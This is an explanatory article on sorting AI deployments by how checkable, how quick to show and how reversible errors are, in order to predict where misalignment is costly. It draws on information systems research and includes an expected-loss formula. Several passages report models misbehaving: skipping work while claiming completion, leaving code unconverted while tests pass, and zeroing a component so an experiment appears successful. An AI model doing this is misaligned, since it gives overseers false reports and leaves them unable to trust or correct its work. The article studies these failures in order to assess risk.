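# Classifying AI deployments by task structure to predict where misalignment will be costly

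## What is being predicted, and from what

Classifying AI deployments by task structure means sorting the jobs people give AI systems by features of the job rather than the system, in order to predict where a badly behaved system will do the most harm. The main features are how easily someone can check the result, how soon an error shows, and whether anyone can undo it. Researchers on information systems and decision aids studied such features long before today's language models. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, came to them later and mostly independently.

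Suppose a software company uses a model to fix bugs and runs automated tests on every change before it goes into the product. A government department uses the same model to write policy memos, which an adviser reads and passes to a minister. In both places, when part of a job is awkward, the model sometimes skips that part and reports the whole job as finished.

At the software company, a half-done fix usually makes a test fail within minutes. An engineer sends the job back, so no customer runs the faulty code. At the department, a memo concludes that the evidence favours a housing subsidy, although the model has read only four of the eleven evaluations on the adviser's list. The memo doesn't mention this. The adviser could find out by reading the evaluations herself, but she wanted to delegate that work. If the subsidy works poorly, the rent figures that show it will arrive years later and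 will also reflect everything else that affects rents, and the department will not get the money back. The habit is the same in both places and may be just as frequent. It does more harm at the department because nobody stops the error early, its effects continue for years, and little of the damage can be repaired.

### Misalignment and capability failure

Misalignment here means that an AI system behaves differently from how its developers or users want, even though it could have done otherwise. A capability failure is an error the system makes because it cannot do better.

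The "could have done otherwise" test comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex. The paper defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. An ability counts even if it takes better prompting or a little extra training to bring it out. In one experiment, Codex received programming problems preceded by three worked examples, which were either correct or subtly wrong. After the buggy examples, it wrote worse code than it had shown it could write. The gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The paper treats this as misalignment but acknowledges that the prompts may have impaired the model's performance simply because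 they were unusual, which would make the bugs a capability failure. It considers this unlikely to explain much, because the training data contained plenty of bad code.

Other definitions depend on the system's objectives or knowledge. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that stems from a problem with the system's objectives, so a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is mistaken, not misaligned. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes misalignment depend on whether the system "knew" that it was causing harm against its developers' intent, where knowledge includes anything in the model or its training that could in principle be used to predict the harm. Under this definition, a joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody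 had told the system about the funeral. The Codex test is easier to apply across many kinds of task because it requires only experiments on what a model can do, not a theory of its goals or knowledge.

The definition deliberately does not mention harm. If every bad outcome counted as misalignment, the claim that misalignment does more damage in some tasks than in others would be true by definition. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, and that the intention must be recorded beforehand, because otherwise almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. The department's model is misaligned even if the four evaluations it read happen to support the right conclusion. Großmann notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR also count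 unauthorised or deceptive behaviour whether or not harm follows. OpenAI now discloses cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published in September 2026 with six reports.

Some research uses the word "misalignment" much more broadly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, counts any breakdown that made a developer correct the agent, even when the agent could not have done better, so its figures mix misalignment with capability failure. It counts a breakdown only if the correction appears in the conversation, which leaves out every fault that the developer missed or fixed without mentioning it.

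A single output seldom shows whether a model was unable to include something important or merely did not. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models reply to people in crisis, investigated this by retesting each model on the criteria it had failed. The model compared replies, one of which met the criterion, and chose blind which was the better message to send. In a separate condition, it also saw the criterion and had to pick the reply that met it. In 85.0% of the failures, weighted by the value of each criterion, the model could identify the right reply when it saw the criterion but had not considered that reply the better one. In 4.1%, it could not tell the replies apart even with the criterion. Inability to recognise a good reply was therefore a minor cause of failure. This does not prove that the models could have written one, since they met the criterion only 53.2% of the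 time when given back their own account of what was missing.

The record of a run can also help by distinguishing kinds of failure that a score sheet would count the same. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs by twelve models. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the project's owner wanted. For example, it might replace a documented rule with its own and defend it, or run a check that printed the violation and never act on it. Another 24 ended in collapse, for instance through malformed commands or an exhausted budget. Even among the 72, some agents may have seen the problem but been unable to fix it.

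Researchers with access to the model, or to many runs, can often tell whether failures come from limited capability or misalignment, but the adviser with only one memo cannot. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compares models on two benchmarks and finds that capability explains 43% and 50% of the differences in how well they align with the task. A component unrelated to capability explains 39% on each, though the evidence for it is borderline on one of the two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how such measurements can mislead. Extra training can make a model forget facts or lose the ability to resist a misleading user, which raises its misalignment score even though its disposition has not changed.

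### Faults that look like success

The distinction still matters to her because some misaligned behaviour produces faulty work that looks good, which ordinary checks are poor at catching.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between repeated attempts. When variance dominates, running the task again often fixes the failure. Much everyday checking, such as a second attempt, a colleague's glance or a spot check of one file in twenty, depends on errors being random. It catches a fair share of random errors because they are no less likely to occur where someone looks.

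Faults that look like success do not occur at random. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes asking Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model's summary described the result as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not. He adds that in many of his examples he could not be sure how much of the problem was misalignment and how much was lack of ability.

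A summer 2026 case study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is less ambiguous. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research assistant on an experiment it objected to, replaced a necessary component with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly. Passing tests and a completed run are normally good evidence that work was done properly, but in these two cases they were no evidence at all, and relying on them would have given a reviewer false confidence.

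Misalignment and concealment do not always go together. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents on separate axes for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). An agent that openly exceeds its instructions is about as easy to catch as one that makes a typing error, and a capability failure can be convincing, as when a fluent answer contains a wrong figure.

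It is also unclear whether consistent faults are the larger problem. Across multiple-choice questions, coding and safety tests, Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason and act, the more of their error is variance. So on long jobs, a repeat run might expose many faults. But they measured models from 2025, and their "bias" includes honest misconceptions, so the result does not show what share of faults pass for success. A repeat run also only helps someone who can compare the results. If two memos disagree, the adviser knows something is wrong, but she still has to work out which one to believe.

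### Deployments and task structure

A deployment is a model doing a particular kind of task for particular people, with particular permissions and checks. Bug fixing with the tests switched on and bug fixing with them switched off are different deployments of the same task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats misalignment as a property of the model, which one can assess on specific inputs by examining the model alone, whereas judging the risk from mistakes or misuse requires looking at the surroundings. The tendency to misbehave may well be in the model, but how much harm the misbehaviour does depends on the deployment.

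Task structure is the part of a deployment that stays the same when the model changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it, including complexity, criticality and cost. Two of the three features that matter most for predicting where misalignment will be costly are on that list.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is what they wanted. A new door key is highly verifiable because turning it once in the lock shows whether it works.

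Feedback delay is the time from when an output takes effect to when its consequences show whether it was good. Someone who plants a fruit tree waits years to learn whether the variety was right for the soil. Tomašev and colleagues have no equivalent. Their "duration" is the time needed to carry out a task, which for planting a tree is an afternoon.

Reversibility is how much of an error's harm someone can remove after finding the error. For example, a person can change an email while it is a draft but can't fully take it back after sending it.

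An error can be easy to recognise and quick to notice but still impossible to undo. Someone who sends a confidential email to the wrong person may notice within seconds, but the recipient has already read it.

### A formula for expected loss

A short formula brings the pieces together:

L = N q [c + (1 − d)(h τ + r)]

This is an ad hoc accounting method for comparing deployments, not an established law. Its results are only as good as the figures put into it.

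| Term | Meaning | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| L | expected loss from misaligned behaviour | the terms below |
| N | number of runs | the deployment |
| q | share of runs with misaligned behaviour | the model, perhaps also the task |
| d | detection rate, the share of misaligned outputs that someone catches before they take effect | verifiability, and the checks in place |
| c | cost of correcting one misaligned run | the task |
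| τ | days from an output taking effect to discovery of the fault | feedback delay |
| h | loss per day until discovery | the stakes |
| r | loss that remains after correction | reversibility |

Out of N runs, N q go wrong, and each costs c to fix whether someone catches it early or late. A fraction 1 − d of these errors gets past the checks, and each one that does causes a loss of h per day for τ days, plus lasting damage r. With perfect detection, the loss falls to N q c, the cost of rework, and the software company is close to that position. The department has a low d, a long τ and a large r, so most of its errors get through and each is expensive. A small improvement Δd in detection saves N q (h τ + r) Δd, so a better check saves the most where errors show late or do lasting damage. Where d is already close to 1, delay and irreversibility add little to the expected loss unless h or r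 is very large.

The three features only partly determine their terms. Verifiability limits what a check can achieve at a given cost, but an adviser in a hurry will have a lower d than her task allows. An audit can make τ shorter than the natural feedback delay. None of the three features measures h, so a memo that nobody can check may still cause very little loss if nothing depends on it. L also excludes the cost of checking, which anyone deciding how much to check would have to add. The same arithmetic works for capability failures, with their own q and d. Faults that look like success lower d and usually lengthen τ.

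One of the formula's two simplifying assumptions is that someone eventually finds every fault. If nobody does, τ is undefined, nobody spends c, and the daily loss continues for as long as the output stays in use. This assumption is least likely to hold for the faults that look most like good work.

The formula also treats its terms as independent, but in practice they often will not be. Damage can become harder to repair the longer it continues, because other people build on the faulty output, so r can grow with τ. Faults that a check misses may also take the longest to surface. An average τ over all faults, including the obvious ones, would then be too short for the missed faults, and L would be too low. Both errors matter most in deployments like the department's.

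The comparison of the company and the department held q constant. However, Redwood Research reports in its essay that overselling and early stopping occur mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check. If that pattern holds in general, poor verifiability raises the loss through both d and q.

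## What information systems research found about tasks, tools and failure

Since about 1970, information systems researchers, who study how organisations use computers, have examined which software suits which jobs. The software was mostly stock-control programs, spreadsheets, databases and, later, statistical models that raise alarms. A stock-control program that suggests a bad order could not have suggested a better one, so its error is a capability failure rather than misalignment. The research can therefore show how errors get past people and how much damage they do (d, τ, h and r in the formula), but it provides almost no evidence about q, the share of runs in which a system misbehaves.

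### Structured and unstructured decisions

Gorry and Scott Morton made an early attempt to sort jobs by their structure in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). They complained that few of the computer systems companies built between 1955 and 1970 had changed how managers made decisions. They thought the builders had no good way of telling which decisions a computer could support.

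Information systems researchers borrowed a framework from the economist Herbert Simon, who divided decision-making into three phases. "Intelligence" means noticing that a decision is needed, "design" means working out the options, and "choice" means picking one. A decision is structured if someone can write down a rule for all three phases, semi-structured if they can do so for only one or two, and unstructured if they can't for any.

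Their example of a fully structured decision is re-ordering stock when demand and delivery times are predictable. Suppose a shop sells D jars of jam a year, pays S for each order whatever its size, and pays H to store one jar for a year. The standard formula for the cheapest order size is

Q = √(2DS / H)

With D = 1,200, S = £20 and H = £0.30, the shop should order 400 jars at a time. A low stock level triggers the decision, the formula produces the answer, and nobody has to choose anything. Anyone can check the result by redoing the arithmetic.

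Gorry and Scott Morton then crossed this distinction with the purpose of the decision, using three categories from Robert Anthony's work on planning and control.

| Purpose | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control: getting specific tasks done | processing a customer's order | scheduling jobs on factory machines |
| Management control: using resources well | short-term forecasting | preparing a budget |
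| Strategic planning: setting goals and policies | choosing the mix of ships in a tanker fleet | buying another company |

The tanker fleet shows that a very expensive decision can still be structured, because a simulation can largely settle it. The housing memo belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

Structure in this sense is close to verifiability. Gorry and Scott Morton observe that people know how to judge a solution to a structured problem, while in unstructured work they may not even agree on the criterion. But people can sometimes recognise a good answer without being able to write a rule for producing one. Factory scheduling, for example, had no good automatic method in 1971, yet a supervisor could see at the end of the week whether the orders had gone out.

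The boundary between structured and unstructured decisions also moves. Well-paid middle managers once handled stock re-ordering, until analysts understood the decision well enough to write a formula that did better on average for standard items. When a decision became structured in this way, the company could automate it and also had a standard for judging the result.

The framework has been tested less than its long use might suggest. In *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, the information people needed varied across types of system in the direction the framework predicts. That supports using the categories to plan what data a system should supply. The experiment did not address whether errors do more harm in unstructured work.

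### The task-technology fit model

By the 1990s, much of the field was studying why people use software, on the assumption that more use meant better work. That assumption is weakest where use is compulsory, since an employer can make everyone use a bad system. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance* (1995), Goodhue and Thompson argued instead that a technology improves someone's work only if the person uses it and it suits the task.

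Their model is a chain:

TASK AND TECHNOLOGY → FIT → USE → PERFORMANCE

Fit also affects performance directly. Suppose the department gives its adviser a document system that sorts by date and can't search by policy, and her task is to compare what eleven evaluations found about one policy. The fit is poor because the system lacks the functions her task requires. If she has a choice, she will use it less and phone a colleague instead, but if the department makes her use it, she will use it constantly and still work slowly. That mandatory use would look like a success in a study that measured only use.

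Goodhue and Thompson measured fit by asking users to rate eight aspects of their systems and of the staff who ran them. According to TheorizeIt's *Task-technology fit*, a reference page on the theory, the questionnaire has between two and ten questions on each aspect.

| Dimension | Roughly what the user rates |
|---|---|
| Quality | whether the data are correct, current and detailed enough |
| Locatability | how easily the user can find data and learn what they mean |
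| Authorisation | whether the user can get access to the data |
| Compatibility | whether data from different sources are consistent |
| Production timeliness | whether scheduled reports arrive on time |
| Systems reliability | whether the system keeps running |
| Ease of use and training | how hard the system is to learn and operate |
| Relationship with users | how well the computing staff understand and support the work |

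They described tasks with three measures: non-routineness, interdependence (how far the work involves other parts of the organisation) and job title. None of these measures whether the user can check an output, when an error would show or whether anyone could undo it. Non-routineness comes nearest, since people often have no standard against which to check unfamiliar work. But some non-routine work is easy to check. A locksmith, for example, can test an unusual key by turning it in the lock. Of the eight dimensions of fit, only quality directly concerns whether the output is right, and the adviser can rate quality accurately only if she can tell whether it is.

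Goodhue and Thompson tested the core of the model on data from more than 600 people in two companies and described it as "moderately supported". A 2026 review by Marikyan and Papagiannidis, published by Newcastle University, reports that fit explained 14% of the variance in perceived performance and use explained 4%. Fit has a real effect, which is a reason to consider the match between task and tool, but it is a weak basis for predicting how any one deployment will turn out.

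The model was worse still at predicting use. Fit explained only 2% of the variance, compared with 40% for the technology acceptance model, a rival theory that people adopt software they find useful and easy to use. Researchers responded by combining the theories. The Newcastle University review describes a version by Dishaw and Strong that explained 51% of the variance in use, compared with 36–41% for the separate models. Zhou, Lu and Wang combined fit with a later theory of acceptance and explained 57.5% of the variance in mobile banking adoption.

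These numbers are much better, but they are for predictions of adoption. An adviser who finds a memo-writing model quick and pleasant will probably adopt it whether or not its memos are sound. Adoption affects expected loss mainly through N, the number of runs. If a tool has undetected faults, a better prediction of its use is therefore a better prediction of how many people the faults will reach.

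Zigurs and Buckland extended the theory to groups in 1998, with group performance as the outcome. Researchers have measured group performance in several ways, including efficiency, output quality, consensus and satisfaction. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because five officials using a meeting tool to decide whether a subsidy works can agree quickly and be satisfied with a mistaken conclusion. The tool may fit the task of reaching agreement without fitting the task of evaluating the subsidy.

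Later studies also failed to support the eight dimensions consistently. Research on tools for managing a company's systems architecture found that only locatability, reliability, timeliness and ease of use had a significant effect. For knowledge management software in Chinese consulting firms, only output quality and compatibility predicted use. A study of electronic health records supported all eight dimensions. In response to such results, many researchers stopped measuring the dimensions separately and instead asked users one or several questions about whether the technology suited their tasks.

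The simpler measure made studies easier to run and their results more consistent, but researchers could no longer use it to diagnose what was wrong with a system, which Goodhue and Thompson had valued. If the adviser answers that a model suits her work "quite well", nobody can tell whether she means that it's fast or that its summaries are accurate. The inconsistent results suggest that the features that matter depend on the job. A classification of AI deployments could easily run into the same problem.

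### User ratings and objective performance

In the original survey, the same people rated both the fit of their systems and their own performance. Someone who likes the computing department may give high marks to both, which would create a correlation even if the systems had no effect on the work. Careless answers would have the opposite effect, hiding a real connection. The 14% could therefore be too high or too low, and a larger survey of the same kind would not show which.

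*User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance* (Goodhue, Klein and March, 2000) reports a controlled experiment that compared carefully validated user ratings of fit with two objective measures of performance. Participants had to use the systems, so differences in willingness to use them could not distort the result. The ratings tracked one measure but showed no statistically significant link with the other. User ratings therefore carry some information about performance, but it is hard to know which aspect they track without measuring performance directly, which reduces the need for the ratings.

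More recent work suggests that the problem extends to AI. Bucinca (2020) ran two online experiments and one in-person study with an AI system that supported decisions about nutrition. In one online experiment, people only predicted the AI's recommendations from its explanations, while in the other they made the nutrition decisions themselves with its help. People's preferences did not predict their performance. The first experiment resembles a common shortcut in testing such tools, which is to check whether users understand the advice and assume they will then decide well.

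Expectations can distort performance as well as ratings. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a 2024 study that found a placebo effect. Even sceptical participants expected the AI to help. In a trial that compares people who know they have an AI tool with people who know they don't, an improvement that seems to come from the tool may therefore come from the belief that it helps. Such a trial needs a placebo group as well as objective measurement.

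Goodhue, Klein and March suggested, but did not test, that ratings might track performance better when users receive feedback on how they did. If they are right, user satisfaction is most informative where errors show quickly, as at the software company, and least informative at the department, where the adviser will have rated hundreds of memos before the first rent figures arrive. Experiments on spreadsheets, described below, give some reason to doubt their suggestion.

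### Systems nobody used

Decision support systems are software that helps people make decisions but leaves the decisions to them. Many failures of these systems cost money without producing a bad decision. Musgrave SVC, part of Ireland's largest grocery distributor, bought a warehouse package in 1998 to run its new chilled-food business. A module called SUGO suggested how much of each product to re-order. Sammon and Carroll report in *The Failure of a Decision Support System in Use* (2001) that the buyers followed its suggestions for about a month, because their superiors told them to, and then stopped.

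Gorry and Scott Morton had used this decision as their example of full structure, but their example came with conditions that chilled food did not meet. SUGO accepted only one delivery time per product per supplier and could not allow for late deliveries. It lost track of a product's sales after a promotion. It also worked from past sales rather than the shops' actual orders, so it missed seasonal changes in demand. Meanwhile the business grew from about 40 shops to more than 480. Whether re-ordering stock is a structured job depends on the products, suppliers and customers involved, so the job's name is not enough to classify it. The same caution applies to classifying an AI deployment by a label such as "coding" or "summarising".

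A year and a half after SUGO was introduced, the IT staff still couldn't see why it wouldn't work and were still asking the buyers why they didn't use it. Sammon and Carroll rely on the buyers' judgement rather than a count of SUGO's errors, so the buyers may have been too harsh. But they were well placed to judge, because they knew how to do the job themselves and unsold chilled food spoils quickly. They kept using the data in the system and worked out the quantities on their own. In terms of the formula, their detection rate was close to 1, so bad suggestions did little harm. The main loss, which L doesn't include, was the money and effort spent on a module that didn't help.

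Other systems never reach users. In *Success Factors for Data Warehouse and Business Intelligence Systems*, Arnott (2008) followed an Australian insurer that wanted to combine data from 13 systems so that its managers could get financial reports without waiting eight days. The first budget was $600,000. The insurer had no IT staff, outside suppliers held all the data, and one project soon became six. The insurer cancelled the whole effort after 15 months and $1 million. A year later, it successfully introduced a smaller system.

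Arnott analysed the project using ten factors from earlier research, including a committed senior sponsor, adequate money, a skilled team, well-defined requirements and control over the project's scope. Most of them describe the organisation rather than the task. Financial reporting is fairly structured work, so someone who looked only at features of the task would have had little reason to expect the project's failure.

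Arnott and Dodson, in *Decision Support Systems Failure* (2008), took a similar approach to two failed projects, a small system for personal use and a large data warehouse. They suggest that managers could also use such factors as an early warning while a project is still running. That would be a harder test of the factors than explaining a failure afterwards, because an analyst who knows a project failed will usually find that it lacked at least one of ten listed factors. Arnott reports the objection that the factors interact and change in importance during a project, and he cites a New Zealand case where the company's history, politics and economic position mattered at least as much as the list did.

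The older literature is a poor source for comparing how often systems fail in structured and unstructured work. In *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research*, Arnott and Pervan (2005) examined 1,020 articles published in 14 journals between 1990 and 2003. They found that almost half the articles made no use of research on judgement and decision-making, and that researchers did a poor job of identifying the systems' clients and users. Readers cannot sort a system's failures by task without knowing who used it and for what.

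### Systems people trusted too much

An unused system wastes the money spent on it, but one that people wrongly trust can keep causing bad decisions. Some of the clearest experiments are on what-if analysis, in which someone enters different assumptions into a model, usually a spreadsheet, and sees the prediction for each.

In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991), people worked on a simulated production scheduling task. What-if analysis improved performance for about half of them and made it worse for the rest, yet all but one believed it had helped. They still believed this after seeing results that showed worse performance with the tool.

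The same researchers returned to the subject in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (1994). *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996) summarises the findings of this study and a related one from the same year. What-if analysis took people significantly longer than deciding unaided and did not significantly improve their decisions, but they considered it significantly more effective. When the researchers offered a simple and powerful decision rule instead, people thought it no better than what-if analysis. Users who misjudge a tool like this may keep using it and pass over a better one.

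The 1991 result counts against the idea that feedback corrects misplaced trust, because people received the evidence quickly and still kept their opinion of the tool. The formula's τ can therefore be much longer than the feedback delay. A short delay allows early discovery only if someone believes the results.

Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that typing in scenarios takes effort, and the psychologist Ellen Langer had shown that active involvement makes people overconfident even about chance events, an effect she called the illusion of control. The second is that seeing many predicted outcomes, some of them good, may make success easier to imagine and so seem more likely. They proposed an experiment with at least 60 business students to separate the two. All the students would see ten scenarios, but only half would type them in. Half would also see the predicted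 results, assigned independently of who typed. If typing alone raised confidence, the cause would be involvement, and if seeing the results raised it, the cause would be imagination. The 1996 paper describes the planned experiment but gives no results, so it doesn't settle the question.

People who rely on a tool for a long time can lose the skills they need to check it. Arnold and Sutton's 1998 theory of technology dominance covers when people rely on intelligent systems, how these systems affect novices and experts in the short term, and whether individuals and whole professions lose expertise in the long term. In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) try to explain how and why deskilling "invariably occurs" in professional work after prolonged use.

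"Invariably" is a strong claim, but there are real examples. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describes an accounting firm where staff lost skills over several years because they relied on automated functions in their software. Losing an obsolete skill may not matter, but the danger is that workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails. One firm is not enough to establish how common this is, but it shows that d can fall over time even though the task and the software stay the same. Musgrave's buyers caught SUGO's mistakes because they could still do the job without it. Buyers who had followed its suggestions for ten years might have caught fewer.

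In a more recent case, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

External tests of this first version gave mixed results. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

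Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the first version of the model with its 2022 replacement on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
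| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

The first version's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors give these when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well partly by reflecting their suspicions, which is little help to a doctor who needs a warning. Wong and colleagues think this may be one reason the model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Epic's internal tests were a proxy check that didn't measure part of what hospitals wanted from the model.

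The comparison measures how accurate the model was, not how often anyone followed its alarms, so it doesn't show that doctors trusted them blindly. Staff who get many false alarms may learn to ignore them. The hospitals' trust looks misplaced, though, because Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

The case also shows that people can learn each patient's outcome fairly soon and still not know whether the tool works. A nurse who sees one false alarm and one useful warning cannot tell what share of sepsis cases the model misses. Wong and colleagues needed thousands of sepsis cases to estimate that share. Users of an AI system would have the same problem if its individual mistakes were easy to see but nobody calculated its error rate.

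### From older tools to AI

The findings about people probably carry over to AI better than the findings about software. An adviser who asks a model for several versions of a memo, changes the assumptions and picks her favorite is doing something close to what-if analysis, and may well come away with the same unwarranted confidence. This is a plausible extrapolation from 1990s research on simulated production scheduling. There is better evidence that the gap between what users prefer and how well they perform carries over, because Bucinca found it with an AI system.

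Task-technology fit carries over less well because the theory is about tools that help a person do a task, so the person's own performance is the natural thing to measure. When the adviser delegates the whole memo, she doesn't do the reading that would have taught her enough to judge it. She could still rate a language model highly on most of the eight dimensions, because it's easy to use, always available and finishes on time. But she can't rate the memo's quality accurately, because she can't see that it draws on four evaluations rather than eleven.

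In 1971, Gorry and Scott Morton expected a decision to become automatic once someone understood it well enough to write down the rule. For decisions that were unstructured in every phase, they thought a computer could only supply data and display it usefully. Language models now write policy memos although nobody has written a rule for a good one, so a department that uses them gets the automation without the standard for judging the result that used to come with it. The category "unstructured", which once marked work that computers would mostly not do, is now useful for marking work that they may do without anyone being able to check it easily.

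Users' opinions also didn't affect what the older tools produced. SUGO's formula made the same bad suggestions whether the buyers liked them or not, and its faults were specific enough for Sammon and Carroll to list in a table. The spreadsheet users of 1991 fooled themselves without help from the software. Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for seeming right to the rater. The gap between ratings and performance was a measurement problem for the older tools, but training on ratings can widen it. The adviser's satisfaction with a model trained this way is therefore weaker evidence about her memos than the buyers' dissatisfaction was about SUGO.

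## How easily an output can be checked, and who checks it

Since users' satisfaction is weak evidence, somebody has to check the output itself. Checking can be hard for several unrelated reasons, so it helps to ask about each one separately.

| Question about the check | Bug fix with automated tests | Housing memo |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone show that the output is right? | Mostly, by running the program | The facts, yes; the conclusion, only by argument |
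| What does a check cost compared with the work? | A few minutes of computer time | A full check means reading the same eleven evaluations |
| Does it cover the whole purpose? | Only the behaviour that the tests exercise | Looking up the references doesn't test the reasoning |
| Is the standard of comparison itself right? | Tests can contain mistakes | There is no reference answer |

### Whether anyone can show that the answer is right

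People can easily recognise some answers that they could not have found themselves. Someone stuck on an anagram, for example, will accept the right word when a friend suggests it. Psychologists call such problems highly demonstrable. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, explains that a group is likely to solve a highly demonstrable problem as long as one member can, an effect known as "truth wins". When a problem is less demonstrable, members who got it wrong may not recognise the right answer when they hear it, so the majority can stay wrong.

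Patrick Laughlin, the psychologist who developed the idea, set four conditions. The group must share a system of concepts, such as the rules of arithmetic, and must have enough information. Members who missed the answer must know enough to recognise it. The member who found it needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the strength of the explanation, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether a majority will change its mind.

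This research is about groups of people. If it carries over to AI, where the model proposes an answer and the adviser has to recognise whether it is right, the likely weak point is the adviser's knowledge. Language models can explain an answer at any length, but a good explanation helps only if the adviser can tell it from an equally fluent bad one.

The memo's conclusion isn't very demonstrable, because economists disagree about what a housing subsidy should achieve and how to weigh the evidence. But anyone with the documents can check many of the memo's statements, such as whether an evaluation found that rents fell, and can see whether the memo mentions that evaluation at all. Calling policy memos "unverifiable" would hide this difference. The model's fault was leaving out seven evaluations, which the adviser could demonstrate to anybody.

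### What a check costs compared with the work

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. A program checks every step, so nobody has to read those lines, but a person still has to read the statement of the theorem to be sure that the computer has checked the right one.

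Benchmarks can also make a kind of work seem much easier to check than it is in use, because they need known answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems whose answers were simple to verify but difficult to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day to solve. Comparing a model's number with the expert's takes seconds, but only because the expert has already done that work. A physicist who gives a model an unsolved problem has no such number, and may have to repeat much of the calculation to check the answer.

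For the adviser, a full check would cost most of the time she hoped to save. A partial check is cheaper and may be enough for some faults. Suppose she picks one of the eleven evaluations at random, reads it and looks for its findings in the memo. The model read only four, so the chance that she picks one it skipped is 7/11, or 64%. If she picks two, the chance that at least one is missing rises to

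1 − (4/11 × 3/10) = 89%

Those are good odds for reading two documents, but they apply only to this fault. If the model had read all eleven evaluations but weighed them badly, her two samples might look fine.

### What a check leaves out

Automated tests are proxy checks. Each test runs the program on a particular input, so a bug fix can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried. A model can also sometimes pass tests without doing the job at all. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits, and a computer can check the proof.

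Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Kleppmann (2025) had expected something like this in *Prediction*. He argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, and that it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

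So verifiability depends on the date as well as the task. A few years ago, engineers could use tests to support the claim that no input under a certain size could crash one of these libraries, but they rarely had the resources to prove it. Gorry and Scott Morton saw decisions become structured when analysts understood them better. Here the decisive change was that checking came to require fewer resources, and anyone who classified these libraries in 2024 would have to reclassify them.

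However, the guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, the places where existing test programs feed data into a library, and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They hold for a modelled Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Within those limits, the program finishes normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. An image library could meet all these conditions and still produce the wrong output, such as an upside-down photograph.

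Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on an x86 chip. x86 chips are harder to model than RISC-V chips and much more widely used. Because the proof concerns the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the chip, and somebody still has to choose a useful property to prove.

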